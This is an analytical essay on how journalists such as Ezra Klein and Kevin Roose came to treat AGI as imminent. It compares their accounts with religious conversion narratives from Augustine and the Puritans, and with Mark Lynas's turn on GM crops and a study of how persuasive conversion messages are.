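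One checkable definition of AGI was financial. Read quotes a report in *The Information* on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI's board had reasonable discretion to decide when that had happened, and the decision would let OpenAI out of the partnership. Read told CJR that journalists who treat AGI as real and close are therefore doing a big favor for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

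AI Now focuses more on how the promise of AGI affects other arguments than on Altman. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that might solve everything takes priority over any particular problem. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed the climate costs of data centers by saying that people weren't going to fix the climate by themselves and AGI had the best chance of doing so. AI Now sees something similar in Klein's interview, where he describes a general feeling that government will have to be taken apart and rebuilt for the age of AGI. It cites Roose for the industry's promise that big advances are "just around the corner".

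In AI Now's view, the harm falls on people whose knowledge comes from outside AI. If AGI is about to change medicine and schools, AI engineers become the experts on both, while nurses and parents just have the change happen to them. This is a reasonable objection even if Klein's sources were right about the date. But neither AI Now's argument nor Read's point about Altman shows that the sources were wrong. A forecast can enrich the people who make it and still come true, so knowing who profits is a reason to check it more carefully.

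Read's deeper complaint is that talk of AGI squeezes a long and continuing process into a single moment, leaving everyone waiting for a "messianic event" after which people will no longer be in control. He would rather journalists report on what AI is already doing to business and politics. Roose and Klein could accept all of this and still think that something much larger was coming.

### Who were the skeptics?

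An appeal to doubters only makes sense if there are some, and Read had trouble finding the people these columns were answering. Klein named nobody. In January 2025, the election forecaster Nate Silver had accused the left of being "totally out to lunch" on AI, but he seemed to Read to be responding to two tweets. Newton named Marcus, then admitted that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly".

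Read told CJR that the most prominent technology columnists at the big newspapers were "unquestionably non-skeptics", and that the *Times* had been a huge driver of the latest wave of enthusiasm. He thought Roose had a different impression because whenever he posts about AI, his replies probably fill up with people calling it a scam, which makes skepticism look universal. Roose had complained of paying a "social penalty" for taking AGI seriously. The complaint helps his case, because people seem more sincere when they suffer for a belief than when they profit from it. Angry replies do real but modest harm to a columnist at the country's most influential newspaper.

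Several people also objected to Newton's two camps. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, shared a response in which Benjamin Riley counted at least nine groups of AI skeptics. Riley placed Willison among the people who study what the models can do and enjoy finding their deficiencies, and Willison thought the label fit. Karpf argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that the technology is real and the hype is manufactured, a position that fits neither camp.

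Newton's argument was stronger when he described what had happened to Marcus's examples. Marcus had shown GPT-2 failing at arithmetic and GPT-3 proposing absurd solutions to everyday problems, and by 2023 GPT-4 got all of his prompts right. Marcus replied that newer models often learn the exact examples that critics publish and then miss slight variations on them. That was a reasonable worry, and anyone could test it by making up variations. Newton complained that skeptics pay too much attention to such failures and too little to what the models can already do.

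The dismissive skeptic was also real. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the left as a movement has largely refused to engage with AI and has convinced itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore all at once. He quotes the left-wing magazine *n+1*, which called the word "intelligence" the industry's greatest marketing feat. He also quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who says the left has given up its role in discussing humanity's long-term future. Achiam is another insider, but anyone can check what the magazine wrote.

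Read himself finds the smug dismissals on Bluesky annoying, so he and Kagan-Kans mostly disagree about which commentators to look at. Outright dismissal was common on social media and in parts of the left, but rare among prominent technology columnists. Roose and Klein were responding to a view that some people did hold, but they weren't nearly as alone among journalists as their tone implied.

### The two columnists in 2026

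Klein returned to the subject on October 18, 2026, in a column called "Would You Press This Button?". *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) describes the column's thought experiment. You can press a button that makes you richer than ever, with new cures, cheap energy and no drudgery. In exchange, something else gets so far ahead of you that you barely understand the world you live in, and you can never take back control. In Klein's parable the something else is China, which stands for AI. Klein is troubled by the choice and thinks he might not press the button. He worries about "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over their lives to machines one sensible decision at a time.

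Since the Buchanan interview, Klein no longer has to rely on people from AI labs telling him that something is about to happen. His most vivid example is now his father, a mathematician, who saw OpenAI's systems solve the central problems of his field in an afternoon. Read wrote in March 2025 that there was growing evidence of a slowdown in AI progress. That part of his case has held up poorly, but his objections to the word AGI don't depend on it.

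Klein uses the father's afternoon, which could have been the middle of a conversion story, to ask whether people should *want* this technology. He had already told his audience in 2025 that it was coming. If he has changed his mind, it is about how much the loss of control should trouble people who are getting richer. Fondacaro objects that this is how things look to people at the top. Most people have always lived among others who understood things they didn't, so being outthought is a new loss mainly for those used to being the smartest in the room. Read had made a similar complaint a year and a half earlier, in the footnote about Klein and his research teams.

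Roose has written a book, *The AGI Chronicles*, about the race to build superintelligence. Its promoters and interviewers present him as a reporter with inside access and don't use his own change of mind as the selling point. CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* covers what he learned while writing it, and in WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* he looks back over 2026 with the editor of the *New Yorker*. In a *New Republic* review, *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?*, Bacharach (2026) says Roose argues in the book that machines will soon surpass us.

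Roose now also co-hosts a podcast called *Machine Gods*. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) describes the tech billionaires in his book as having fought for a decade or more over whether AI could escape its creators. "Quasi-religious" in that title refers to the people building AGI. Roose is chronicling their pursuit, which is easier to defend than being a convert to it.

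## Augustine and the Puritans: the religious conversion story

NPR's description of the pursuit of AGI as "quasi-religious" invites a comparison with stories of actual religious conversion. The most influential of these is in Book Eight of Augustine's *Confessions*. Augustine, who later became a bishop in his native North Africa, was a professor of rhetoric in Milan in 386 when, by his account, he broke down in a garden and gave himself to God.

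### The garden in Milan

At the start of Book VIII, Augustine has no doubts left about God. He says he wanted steadfastness, not more certainty. Sex holds him back, and so does a career he no longer enjoys but hasn't left. As a younger man he had prayed, "Grant me chastity and continence, but not yet."

Augustine then hears about one conversion after another. Simplicianus, an old churchman, tells him about Victorinus, a professor of rhetoric so eminent that he had a statue in the Roman Forum. Victorinus used to say privately that he was already a Christian, and Simplicianus would answer that he'd believe it when he saw him in church. "Is it then the walls that make Christians?" Victorinus would ask. He was afraid of offending his pagan friends. When he finally came forward, the priests offered to let him profess his faith in private, but he did it in front of everyone. Augustine, who also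 taught rhetoric, was eager to imitate him, and says Simplicianus told him the story for that reason. He also observes that well-known converts draw many others after them.

Next a court official named Ponticianus visits and notices Paul's letters on a game table. He tells Augustine and his friend Alypius about the Egyptian monk Antony, and about two imperial agents in Trier who found a book on Antony's life while out walking. One of them began to read it and immediately decided to leave the emperor's service. The other joined him, and their fiancées took vows of their own. Ponticianus had been with the two men that afternoon. He congratulated them, wept over himself and went back to the palace, so even in Augustine's account the story doesn't lead everyone to change their life.

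Ashamed that uneducated people were getting to heaven ahead of him, Augustine rushed into the garden, where he tore his hair and hit his forehead. He imagined Continence as a woman surrounded by chaste people, asking whether he couldn't do what they had done. Then, as he wept under a fig tree, he heard a child next door chanting, "Pick it up, read it." Like the people Lamont studied, he first ruled out the ordinary explanation, because he couldn't think of a children's game with those words. He decided that God was telling him to open the Bible, because he remembered that Antony had walked into a church, heard a verse and obeyed it as if it were meant for him. Augustine opened Paul's letters at a passage in Romans about giving up drunkenness and lust and putting on Christ, and his hesitation vanished. His friend Alypius read the next verse, applied it to himself and converted too.

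A Bible verse had converted Antony, and reading Antony's biography had converted the agents. Augustine heard the agents' story before he reached the garden, so he already knew what a conversion was supposed to look like and was ready to treat a verse the way Antony had.

The historian Paula Fredriksen argued in 1986 that Augustine described his conversion differently in the works he wrote soon afterward than in the *Confessions*, and she returned to the argument in a chapter of *Celebrating Arthur Darby Nock* (Calhoun, Kelhoffer and Rothschild, 2021). In the four early treatises he sees the face of Philosophy, whereas in the *Confessions*, written about eleven years later, he sees the face of Continence. In the treatises he treats evil as a philosophical problem. In the *Confessions* he is a sinner whose will can't free itself, an idea he developed while struggling with Romans in Africa during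 the 390s. In Fredriksen's reconstruction, the summer of 386 came down to three tired decisions: to stop sleeping with women, to seek baptism and to resign his professorship. She grants that this "was not nothing", but finds the passionate conviction only in the *Confessions*.

The later version, in which God himself picks Augustine out, also gave him a good reply to his critics. By 397 he was a bishop, and rivals and colleagues accused him of still secretly belonging to the Manichaeans, a sect he had once spoken for in public.

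*An Analysis of Augustine's Conversional Reading* supports Fredriksen. It finds that the passages of Paul most important to the conversion in Book VIII are missing from Augustine's writings for eight years afterwards, though it doesn't dispute that his conversion was sincere and permanent. Their absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the early works are philosophical dialogues, and Augustine might well not mention crying under a tree while debating whether certainty is possible. Fredriksen's claim about the meaning Augustine gave the event is better supported. Augustine couldn't have understood it in 386 as he did in 397, because he hadn't yet worked out the ideas.

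In *Conversion and Text*, Morrison argues that the experience of conversion and the written account are different kinds of thing, and that only fiction can connect them. That seems too strong for a convert who left dated papers, as Augustine did, because historians can use them to see which parts of his story came later.

### Admission to a Puritan church

The Puritans of seventeenth-century New England made the conversion story a requirement for church membership. Edmund Morgan, in *Visible Saints* (1963), traces the practice to Massachusetts in the 1630s. Earlier congregations of strict English Protestants had asked new members to understand the faith and behave decently. The Massachusetts churches also wanted signs of saving grace, which showed that God had already chosen the applicant and begun to change them. Members could take communion and have their children baptized, and in Massachusetts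 only male members could vote for the colony's government.

The elders first questioned applicants in private and then announced their names so that members could report any misconduct. Applicants then told the congregation how they had received grace, answered questions and waited for the members to decide. Churches differed on whether women should speak in public or tell their stories to the elders.

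Ministers had divided conversion into stages, and Morgan describes a ten-stage version by the English theologian William Perkins. It begins with listening to sermons, often after some misfortune. The listener learns God's law, recognizes their own sins and despairs. Then they start to take the promise of mercy seriously, feel a first spark of faith, fight off doubt and gain some assurance. Finally they grieve over sin because it is sin, and try to obey. The doubts were never supposed to stop completely. Puritans thought that anyone who felt completely safe was probably deceiving themselves, so applicants had to express hope without claiming certainty.

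Thomas Shepard, the minister at Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote down about fifty of these accounts between 1638 and 1645. In one of the shorter ones, Edward Hall says that the preaching of a Mr. Glover first showed him his misery. He moved to a place without such preaching, and the verse about gaining the world and losing one's soul kept coming back to him. He wanted to return, but by then Glover had left. Later sermons on the need to be born again convinced him that he had been relying on his religious duties instead of Christ. After that, he finally began to hope that Christ would accept him. Unlike Augustine, who heard a voice in a garden, Hall describes a change that took several years and more than one preacher, and he goes through most of Perkins's early stages in order.

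Applicants like Hall learned the stages from sermons, from talking with other believers and from listening to their neighbors' accounts. Morgan thought their own accounts followed the pattern closely enough to look stereotyped. Patricia Caldwell found more variety. In *The Puritan Conversion Narrative* (1983), she compared the New England accounts with ones from congregations in England and Ireland, and noticed that many New Englanders said they had crossed the ocean hoping to feel closer to God and then felt nothing. That disappointment isn't one of Perkins's stages, so the applicants were also using the form to say things the ministers hadn't taught them.

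### Sudden and gradual conversion

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, distinguished two kinds of conversion in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). In both, a person who feels divided and in the wrong becomes unified and feels in the right. A gradual convert builds new habits bit by bit, mostly through deliberate effort, while a sudden convert gives up trying and the change seems to come from outside. James suspected that sudden conversions had usually been developing unconsciously for a long time. He didn't think this ruled out God, and he told readers to judge a conversion by the life that followed it.

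He also quotes the eighteenth-century minister Jonathan Edwards on how honest people come to tell such similar stories. Edwards wrote that converts often have a confused jumble of experiences at first. They then pick out the parts that resemble the steps they have heard about and keep returning to those parts, while the rest fade. If Fredriksen is right, Augustine did something similar, converting gradually over the 390s but describing the change as sudden. She includes James among the many readers who took Augustine at his word.

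In AI slang, someone who has suddenly converted to the belief that AGI is near is "AGI-pilled", after the film *The Matrix*, in which the hero swallows a red pill and discovers that his world is fake. In *The Phenomenology of Getting AGI-Pilled*, Rinehart (2026) applies the word to Nita Farahany, a Duke law professor who told a panel about the moment she realized that language models could write as well as a person. Rinehart says people in this position are first amazed by the machine and then find that they can't explain how they differ from it. But Farahany's realization was about what models can already do, and she could have had it without expecting AGI by any particular date. Rinehart doesn't compare it to a religious conversion. He brings up religion when he likens the fear that AI will kill everyone to the Tower of Babel and the Fall of Man.

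Jasmine Sun, in *agi (disambiguation)*, describes a gradual change. For two years in San Francisco, Sun tried to "shut out singularity talk", but "one by one" acquaintances "started converting". Sun then asked friends for introductions to the "most AGI-pilled person you know", drew up a syllabus of important forum posts and papers, and used language models every day. Puritans preparing for church admission turned to sermons and neighbors in much the same way, though they also needed the congregation's vote. By the end, Sun thinks AI really matters but "wouldn't call myself a believer yet".

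### Four marks of a convert's speech

In *The Convert as a Social Type* (1983), the sociologists David Snow and Richard Machalek proposed recognizing converts by four habits of speech, without having to know what they were thinking. The paper drew on Snow's fieldwork with an American Buddhist movement.

Converts reinterpret their old life in the light of the new belief, so that what once seemed sensible now looks like blindness. Guzey does a little of this when he turns his file of ChatGPT's blunders into evidence of its intelligence. Sun remembers finding the believers' talk "immature and willfully obtuse" but doesn't say that this was a mistake. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, hardly mentions his past. He admits that he has become "deeply convinced" that AI is underhyped but finds it "hard to act on that knowledge", and that most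 articles in his magazine are about other things. Augustine was in the same position at the start of Book VIII, already sure of his belief but not yet living by it.

Converts also explain everything by one cause. Freddie deBoer, a hostile critic of AI enthusiasts, offers what looks like a clear case in *The Rage of the AI Guy*. The blogger Scott Alexander had written a long and careful piece on screening embryos for disease. Near the end he asked whether people would still be growing old and injecting insulin for Type II diabetes in 2070, adding, "If not, what are we even doing here?" DeBoer takes Alexander to mean that AI will have made new medical technology pointless, and is dismayed by how little evidence he gives for this compared with everything else in the piece.

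deBoer's complaint about the evidence is fair, but the mark fits badly, because by his own account the rest of Alexander's piece is patient technical analysis. The question isn't out of place there either. Alexander gives the average age of diagnosis as 45, so a child from an embryo screened in 2025 would reach it in about 2070, and parents deciding whether to pay for screening do have to guess what medicine will be like by then. deBoer comes closer to having a single explanation himself. He thinks that Alexander, Mounk, Klein, Roose and the crowds on Reddit are all really saying "take this weight from off of me."

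The third mark is refusing comparisons. To someone who has found the one truth, comparing it to another belief makes it sound like one option among many. Writers on AI mostly lack this mark, since they make comparisons readily. Mounk calls the present "at a conservative estimate, analogous to the Industrial Revolution", and also brings in the railways and the dot-com crash. Sun compares AGI to the tipping points in climate science, where arguing over the exact date of disaster can distract people from damage already under way.

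Mounk does refuse one comparison, about jobs. Economists point out that earlier machines created new kinds of work. He answers that "never before in the history of humanity" have people faced a general intelligence that has a body and outperforms most of them at most tasks. So he uses the Industrial Revolution to judge how big the change will be, but not to predict what will happen to workers. This is convenient for his argument, but he gives a reason that an economist can dispute. Snow and Machalek had in mind a refusal that is less open to argument.

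Finally, converts act as converts everywhere, not only in religious settings. Roose's "I believe" statements are a weak example because they appeared in a technology column, where they fit. Alexander's remark about diabetes is a better example, but a small one, and Mounk, by his own account, does the opposite. Will Douglas Heaven (2025) reports in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review, that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, is said to have led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings. The chants sound like a religious revival, but they took place at a company whose stated purpose is AGI. Published essays are poor evidence for this mark anyway, because it concerns how people talk in settings such as family dinners and dentist appointments.

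Clifford Staples and Armand Mauss tested the four marks on evangelical Christians in 1987 and concluded that only the first is specific to converts. Committed lifelong believers also showed the other three. Many engineers at the big AI companies grew up reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for decades, and some of them may never have been skeptics. Those engineers would not be converts, however fervent they sound.

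### Is belief in AGI a religion?

deBoer's wider argument is that people have always expected the world to be transformed in their own lifetimes. His examples include Christians, Muslims awaiting the Mahdi, the Jacobins, and the Xhosa, many of whom starved after a girl prophesied that slaughtering their cattle would drive out the British. He explains the excitement about AI by a deep dissatisfaction with modern life and by a natural tendency to feel that one's own time is the most important. What the believers want, he thinks, is deliverance from pointless meetings, student loans, aging and death.

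Some of them surely do want that. But Mounk's list of what AI might bring includes mass poverty, pestilence and human extinction, which people rarely want. deBoer could reply that even doom is flattering if it makes our own time special. But then his theory would explain hope and dread equally well, and it would fit anyone who expected AI to have large effects, whether or not they had good reasons.

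Mounk does no better at explaining the other side, calling attempts to deny the coming revolution "little more than cope". The exchange also shows how unreliable such guesses are. When deBoer speculated about how Mounk writes his essays, Mounk objected strongly, and deBoer added a note accepting his denial.

Heaven compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, though he admits that the analogy is imperfect and that many believers have achieved remarkable things. He says both offer a hidden truth, a hope of salvation and a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment. His best evidence of this flexibility is that enthusiasts disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 moved their dates for AGI back and went on believing.

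Heaven compares this to an Arizona group called People Unlimited, whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two of the founders, the rest concluded that the dead must have done something wrong. I don't think the two cases are alike. The Arizona group explained away the deaths to keep its belief, while someone who pushes back their AGI forecast after a weak release has changed their view in response to evidence. The cases would be more alike if the forecast dates kept slipping for decades and nobody ever became less confident.

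Heaven suggested to David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, that AGI sounded like an article of faith. Krueger said this was "completely backwards", because it takes faith to believe that AGI *won't* come. He then conceded that nobody knows for sure.

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, is harsher than Heaven. His *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) retells the standard AGI scenario as a prophecy of the end times, in which a godlike machine arrives, the faithful upload their minds to it and everyone else suffers the robot apocalypse. Lindsay also argues that the story contradicts itself, since AI is supposed to bring both order and chaos, and that anything follows from a contradiction. That rule of logic is valid, but it doesn't apply here, because listing possible outcomes is no more a contradiction than a doctor saying that a patient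 may recover or may die.

By August 2026 the comparison had reached the *Washington Post*, where Shullenberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, called Silicon Valley "a burned-over district for the 21st century". The original burned-over district was the part of New York State that religious revivals swept through in the early nineteenth century. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) makes the comparison most systematically, with six steps: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Predictions about AI fit these steps well, and Thelot concludes that warnings about AI are therefore "of less concern in the making of policy".

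A story's form can't show whether what it predicts will happen. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. A warning about a real asteroid would follow several of the six steps, and a government that ignored it because it sounded like the Book of Revelation would be making a terrible mistake.

Thelot cites a list of more than two hundred failed predictions of apocalypse. The list shows how easily people come to expect one without good evidence, so a prophet's conviction shouldn't persuade anybody. But deBoer lists changes that did transform ordinary life: cars, electric light and the fall in deaths in childbirth. Comparing AI with Revelation doesn't show whether AI belongs with the failed prophecies or with these changes.

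For that, people have to look at AI itself. A Puritan congregation had to judge the convert's story because nobody could see grace directly, but forecasts about AI, including the doubters' forecasts, can be checked. deBoer offered a detailed scenario that he called plausible, in which coding assistants would be limited to editing and tidying up existing code. Models now complete day-long software tasks, so that part has failed. He also foresaw online life filled with AI slop, and Turner would say he got that right.

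Lindsay put the chances of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". A month or so earlier, Krueger had said that it was maybe five years away. Lindsay's forecast was bolder, because he will have been badly wrong if AGI arrives in 2030, whereas Krueger said "maybe" and will have been much less wrong if it doesn't.

They may not even agree on whether AGI has arrived, since Lindsay counts only a single system that exceeds human abilities in *all* areas. Sun expects that some company will announce AGI, people will argue online about whether it counts, and the world will look much as it did the day before. A date can settle the disagreement only if both sides have agreed beforehand on what counts as AGI.

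## Mark Lynas on genetically modified crops: a conversion story tested by experiment

Augustine observed that well-known converts draw many others after them. In 2017 four researchers tested a similar idea using video of Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who used to destroy genetically modified (GM) crops and now defends them. GM crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, for example to make them resist pests.

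### The Oxford speech

Lynas (2013) began a speech to the Oxford Farming Conference, transcribed as *Mark Lynas on the benefits of GM*, by apologizing for "having spent several years ripping up GM crops" and for helping to start the movement against them. In the 1990s he heard that Monsanto, an American seed and chemical company, was putting GM soya into food, and he thought something was bound to go horribly wrong. Later he wrote books about climate change, for which he had to learn statistics and read scientific papers. He lectured climate skeptics about the importance of scientific consensus. Yet in 2008 he was still attacking GM crops in the *Guardian*, though he doubts he had ever read a peer-reviewed paper on plant science.

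A commenter on his last such article asked whether he also opposed the wheel, since big car companies marketed it. "So I did some reading," Lynas told the farmers. He then went through his old beliefs, saying "I'd assumed" five times and correcting himself each time. He had assumed that GM crops needed more chemicals, but pest-resistant cotton and maize needed less insecticide. He had assumed that nobody wanted them, but farmers in India and Brazil had been so keen that they planted pirated seed. This is Jefferson's "At first I thought" pattern, and plenty of people still held the beliefs he was correcting. Lynas finished with the usual appeal, asking his listeners to question their own beliefs and telling the campaigners to get out of the way.

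The speech crashed his website, and within days he reported more than 130,000 downloads. But he had changed his mind years earlier. Matthews (2013), in *The Repentant Environmentalist*, traces the change to a *New Statesman* article of January 2010, followed by a television documentary, a book and a piece in the *Times*. A month before Oxford, Lynas told an audience at a plant research center in Norwich that he might have been there before, to trash their sugar beet, and they laughed. Matthews runs GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, and he wants the Oxford apology to look staged, but his dates are accurate. The journalist Keith Kloor, who has little patience with the campaigners, also says in *Mark Lynas Responds to His Detractors* (Kloor, 2013) that Lynas had converted several years earlier.

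Lynas never claimed a sudden conversion. Discover's *The Anti-Science Tent* quotes him saying in 2011 that there was no "Road to Damascus" moment, only a gradual opening of his mind. He said much the same after the Oxford speech, in the Maclean's interview *Mark Lynas in conversation with Charlie Gillis*. His accounts of what changed his mind vary. At Oxford he made the comment about the wheel the most dramatic part of the story. He told Gillis that the decisive realization was that GM crops could be good for the environment. A profile in the Taipei Times (2011) describes a "eureka moment" when he read a book by Stewart Brand, another environmentalist who had publicly backed genetic engineering. All of these could have played a part in a change that took years. The best-known version condenses that change into one scene, as happened with Augustine's conversion.

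### How much of an opponent had he been?

Lynas's claim to have helped start the movement made his change of mind much more striking. Matthews quotes a Scottish farming paper that found him credible because he was "a self-confessed founder of the anti-GM movement". GMWatch's *Background Briefing* (2013) is a joint statement by nineteen people, including former heads of Greenpeace UK and Friends of the Earth, who say he was not a founder. They accept that he took part in the movement and pulled up crops. Sue Mayer, science director of Greenpeace UK in the early 1990s, wrote to Lynas that she had somehow "missed the fact" that he helped start it.

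Matthews's most telling evidence is that Lynas, in the speech, listed among his discoveries that "Terminator" seeds had never reached the market. These seeds grow into plants whose own seed is sterile, so farmers can't save any for the next year. Campaigners had fought them publicly in the 1990s, and in 1999 Monsanto promised not to sell them. A leader of the movement would surely have known about one of its biggest victories.

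When Kloor asked him for specifics, Lynas said that he had organized much of it in secret and had to protect other people. He named one action, an occupation of Monsanto's offices, for which he says he booked the buses and printed the leaflets (quoted in GMWatch's *Responses to The Repentant Environmentalist*). In a later interview, *Marek Bidwell speaks to Mark Lynas, author of Seeds of Science*, Lynas says that a Greenpeace campaigner named Jim Thomas told him in 1996 what Monsanto was doing, and that he helped destroy GM oilseed rape three years later. Thomas is one of the nineteen who signed the statement. If Greenpeace already had a campaigner explaining the issue to him, "helped to start" overstates Lynas's role, though he clearly took an active part.

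This background makes Lynas's change of mind less surprising, though it has no bearing on how much insecticide a cotton plant needs. According to Matthews, Lynas has admitted that he wrote the 2008 *Guardian* article in twenty minutes without any research, and it seems to be the only one about GM crops among his fifty or so pieces on the paper's website. He had been willing to break the law for a belief he had hardly examined, and people give up such beliefs more easily than ones they have studied for years.

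Lynas told Gillis that after his change of mind he could go to a party without knowing who there was no longer speaking to him. On Twitter, the Indian environmentalist Vandana Shiva said his call for farmers to be free to plant GM crops was like giving rapists the freedom to rape. Gillis also asked him how anyone could know he wasn't massaging the truth now, if he had done it before. "This isn't about me," Lynas answered. "It's about the evidence and the truth."

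### The experiment

Lyons and colleagues tested whether audiences see it that way. They compared two explanations of why conversion stories persuade. One is that people trust the convert more, because someone who gives up friends and admits a mistake seems to care about the truth. Researchers call this a costly signal. The other is that people find the convert's arguments stronger. A convert has to describe the old belief before rejecting it, so the story becomes a two-sided message, one that states the opposing view and answers it. Earlier research had found that such messages usually persuade better than one-sided ones.

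In March and April 2017, 727 American adults took an online survey in which they each watched one of three clips from the Oxford speech. In the plain advocacy clip, Lynas lists four benefits of GM crops. In the short conversion clip, he gives his four old beliefs, calls them myths and replaces each with the matching benefit. In the full conversion clip, he also explains how his work on climate change led him to reconsider.

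Participants then answered five questions about GM food, such as whether they would be comfortable eating it and whether they would support a ban on growing it. The researchers combined the answers into a single attitude score. Participants also rated Lynas on six qualities, including honesty and expertise, and each of his four arguments on six measures, such as whether their friends would find it convincing.

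| | Plain advocacy | Short conversion | Full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of clip | 1 min 30 s | 1 min 23 s | 3 min 15 s |
| Viewers who said Lynas had changed his mind | 54% | 92% | 91% |
| Argument strength, seven-point scale | baseline | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Speaker's credibility, seven-point scale | baseline | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Effect on attitudes by way of argument strength | baseline | +0.15 | +0.15 |

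Both conversion clips made the arguments seem stronger by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's ratings vary). Participants who rated the arguments one point higher scored 0.53 higher on attitudes toward GM food. Multiplying the 0.28 increase in perceived strength by 0.53 gives the 0.15 in the last row, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation in attitudes.

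The researchers did not find that the conversion story persuaded people by making Lynas seem more credible, or by changing whether they thought he had gathered new information, was thoughtful or had let others manipulate him. The extra two minutes in which Lynas explains *how* he changed his mind made no detectable difference. Whether participants were environmentalists did not reliably matter either, which is surprising, since Lynas was telling environmentalists that their respect for climate science should lead them to accept GM crops.

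Viewers of the short clip learned that Lynas used to believe the opposite, but they rated him almost exactly as viewers of the plain clip did. This result fits poorly with Lamont's view that "I used to be a skeptic" helps mainly by making the speaker look better.

### What the experiment leaves open

*Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release about its own study, said that people who saw the conversion message "had a more favorable attitude toward GM foods". The accepted manuscript doesn't show this directly. Its tables give the effect that passes through argument strength and a small remaining effect in the opposite direction, but not the total effect. In this kind of model, the total is the sum of the two, about 0.08 for the short clip and 0.13 for the full one. The main analysis covers 597 people in three groups, which gives a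 margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way, so it isn't clear that either conversion clip changed attitudes more than plain advocacy did.

The evidence for the indirect effect is also weaker than it looks. Lyons and colleagues assigned the clips at random, so the clips probably did cause the 0.28 rise in perceived argument strength. But they couldn't randomly assign how strong participants found the arguments. Participants who already liked GM crops would tend to rate arguments for them highly, and that could produce much of the link between argument strength and attitudes. The questions also overlap. One of the six ratings of each argument was whether it "helped me feel confident about GM crops", and one of the five attitude questions was how confident participants were that GM foods are safe. Participants answered the attitude questions first, so some may have rated the arguments to match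 those answers.

The credibility finding has a different problem. More than half of the comparison group, who saw plain advocacy, said Lynas had changed his mind, though nothing in their clip was meant to tell them so. Perhaps the question gave them the idea. But if they already believed it while watching, any extra trust people give converts would have raised his ratings in that group too, and the experiment would have missed most of it. People who trust Lynas more may also rate his arguments more highly, in which case the analysis would attribute the effect of that trust to his arguments.

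The manuscript is also slightly inconsistent about the effect through credibility. For the full clip, it gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.0023 to 0.0234, which excludes zero and would normally count as an effect, but Lyons and colleagues report none. In an appendix version with fewer statistical controls, the interval includes zero. A missing minus sign in the main text would explain the discrepancy. Either way, the estimate is about 0.01, much smaller than the 0.15 for argument strength.

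A fourth clip would have helped more than any of these repairs. It would have shown a speaker who had never opposed GM crops listing the same four worries and answering them. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the conversion clips' advantage came entirely from answering objections, which anyone can do. The result for the full clip suggests that it did, because including more of the conversion story did not increase the effect.

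Lyons and colleagues mention other limits. They tested only one speaker, one topic and one direction of conversion, toward the scientific consensus. Only 8% of participants said they knew a lot about genetic modification, and fewer than one in five thought it very important. People with firmer opinions might have argued back.

### Converts on other subjects

Earlier experiments did find that audiences trust converts. Lyons and colleagues describe one by Dutton (1973), in which speakers who had abandoned a comfortable position seemed more trustworthy and changed more minds than those who gave their organization's official line. Levine and Valle (1975) found that people thought better of a reformed alcoholic warning against drink than of a lifelong teetotaler. Reich and Tormala (2013) argued that contradicting oneself persuades only when the audience can think of a good reason for it, such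 as new information.

Speakers can also surprise an audience without having converted. The economists Chiang and Knight (2011) studied newspaper endorsements in American presidential elections. Readers were more likely to support a candidate after their paper endorsed him, but a left-leaning paper that endorsed the Democrat had less influence than a neutral or right-leaning one that did so. Likewise, a right-leaning paper that endorsed the Republican had less influence than a neutral or left-leaning one. Readers only had to know which way the paper usually leaned, not how its editors had struggled with their doubts.

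The closest follow-ups to the Lynas experiment concern COVID-19 vaccines. In *Facing the Strain* (2023), Jeff Conlin of the University of Kansas and four colleagues compared conversion messages with plain advocacy. The University of Kansas' *Study finds conversion messages effective in reaching vaccine-hesitant populations* (2022) describes the conversion message, in which someone called Jamie is unsure about the vaccine but decides to get it after a brother-in-law who is a doctor says it is safe. Among hesitant participants, Jamie's story improved attitudes and intentions more than plain advocacy did, and this time the effect came through the credibility of the source. Participants who had few doubts were more likely to look for flaws in the story.

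*Re-Routing Persuasion* (Conlin, Kumble and colleagues, 2024) then tested only people who hadn't had the vaccine. Conversion messages again led to better attitudes, and the paper reports the effect itself, which the Lynas manuscript leaves out. The messages didn't directly reduce resistance to getting the shot. Argument strength, which fully explained the effect in the Lynas study, explained none of it here. The effect came instead from readers feeling that the writer was like them.

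The differences between the messages may account for this. Jamie offers hardly any argument beyond a doctor's word, so readers have little to judge except Jamie, whereas Lynas gives four arguments in under a minute and a half. A hesitant reader can also easily identify with Jamie, but few Americans share Lynas's experience of ripping up a field of oilseed rape.

A surprising speaker also needs an audience that already trusts them. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* reports surveys of unvaccinated Republicans, about 40% of whom had a great deal of confidence in Donald Trump's advice on the vaccine. In the second survey, only 23% said the same of their own doctor. Converts often lose this trust, and many anti-GM campaigners had stopped listening to Lynas by the time he had something to tell them.

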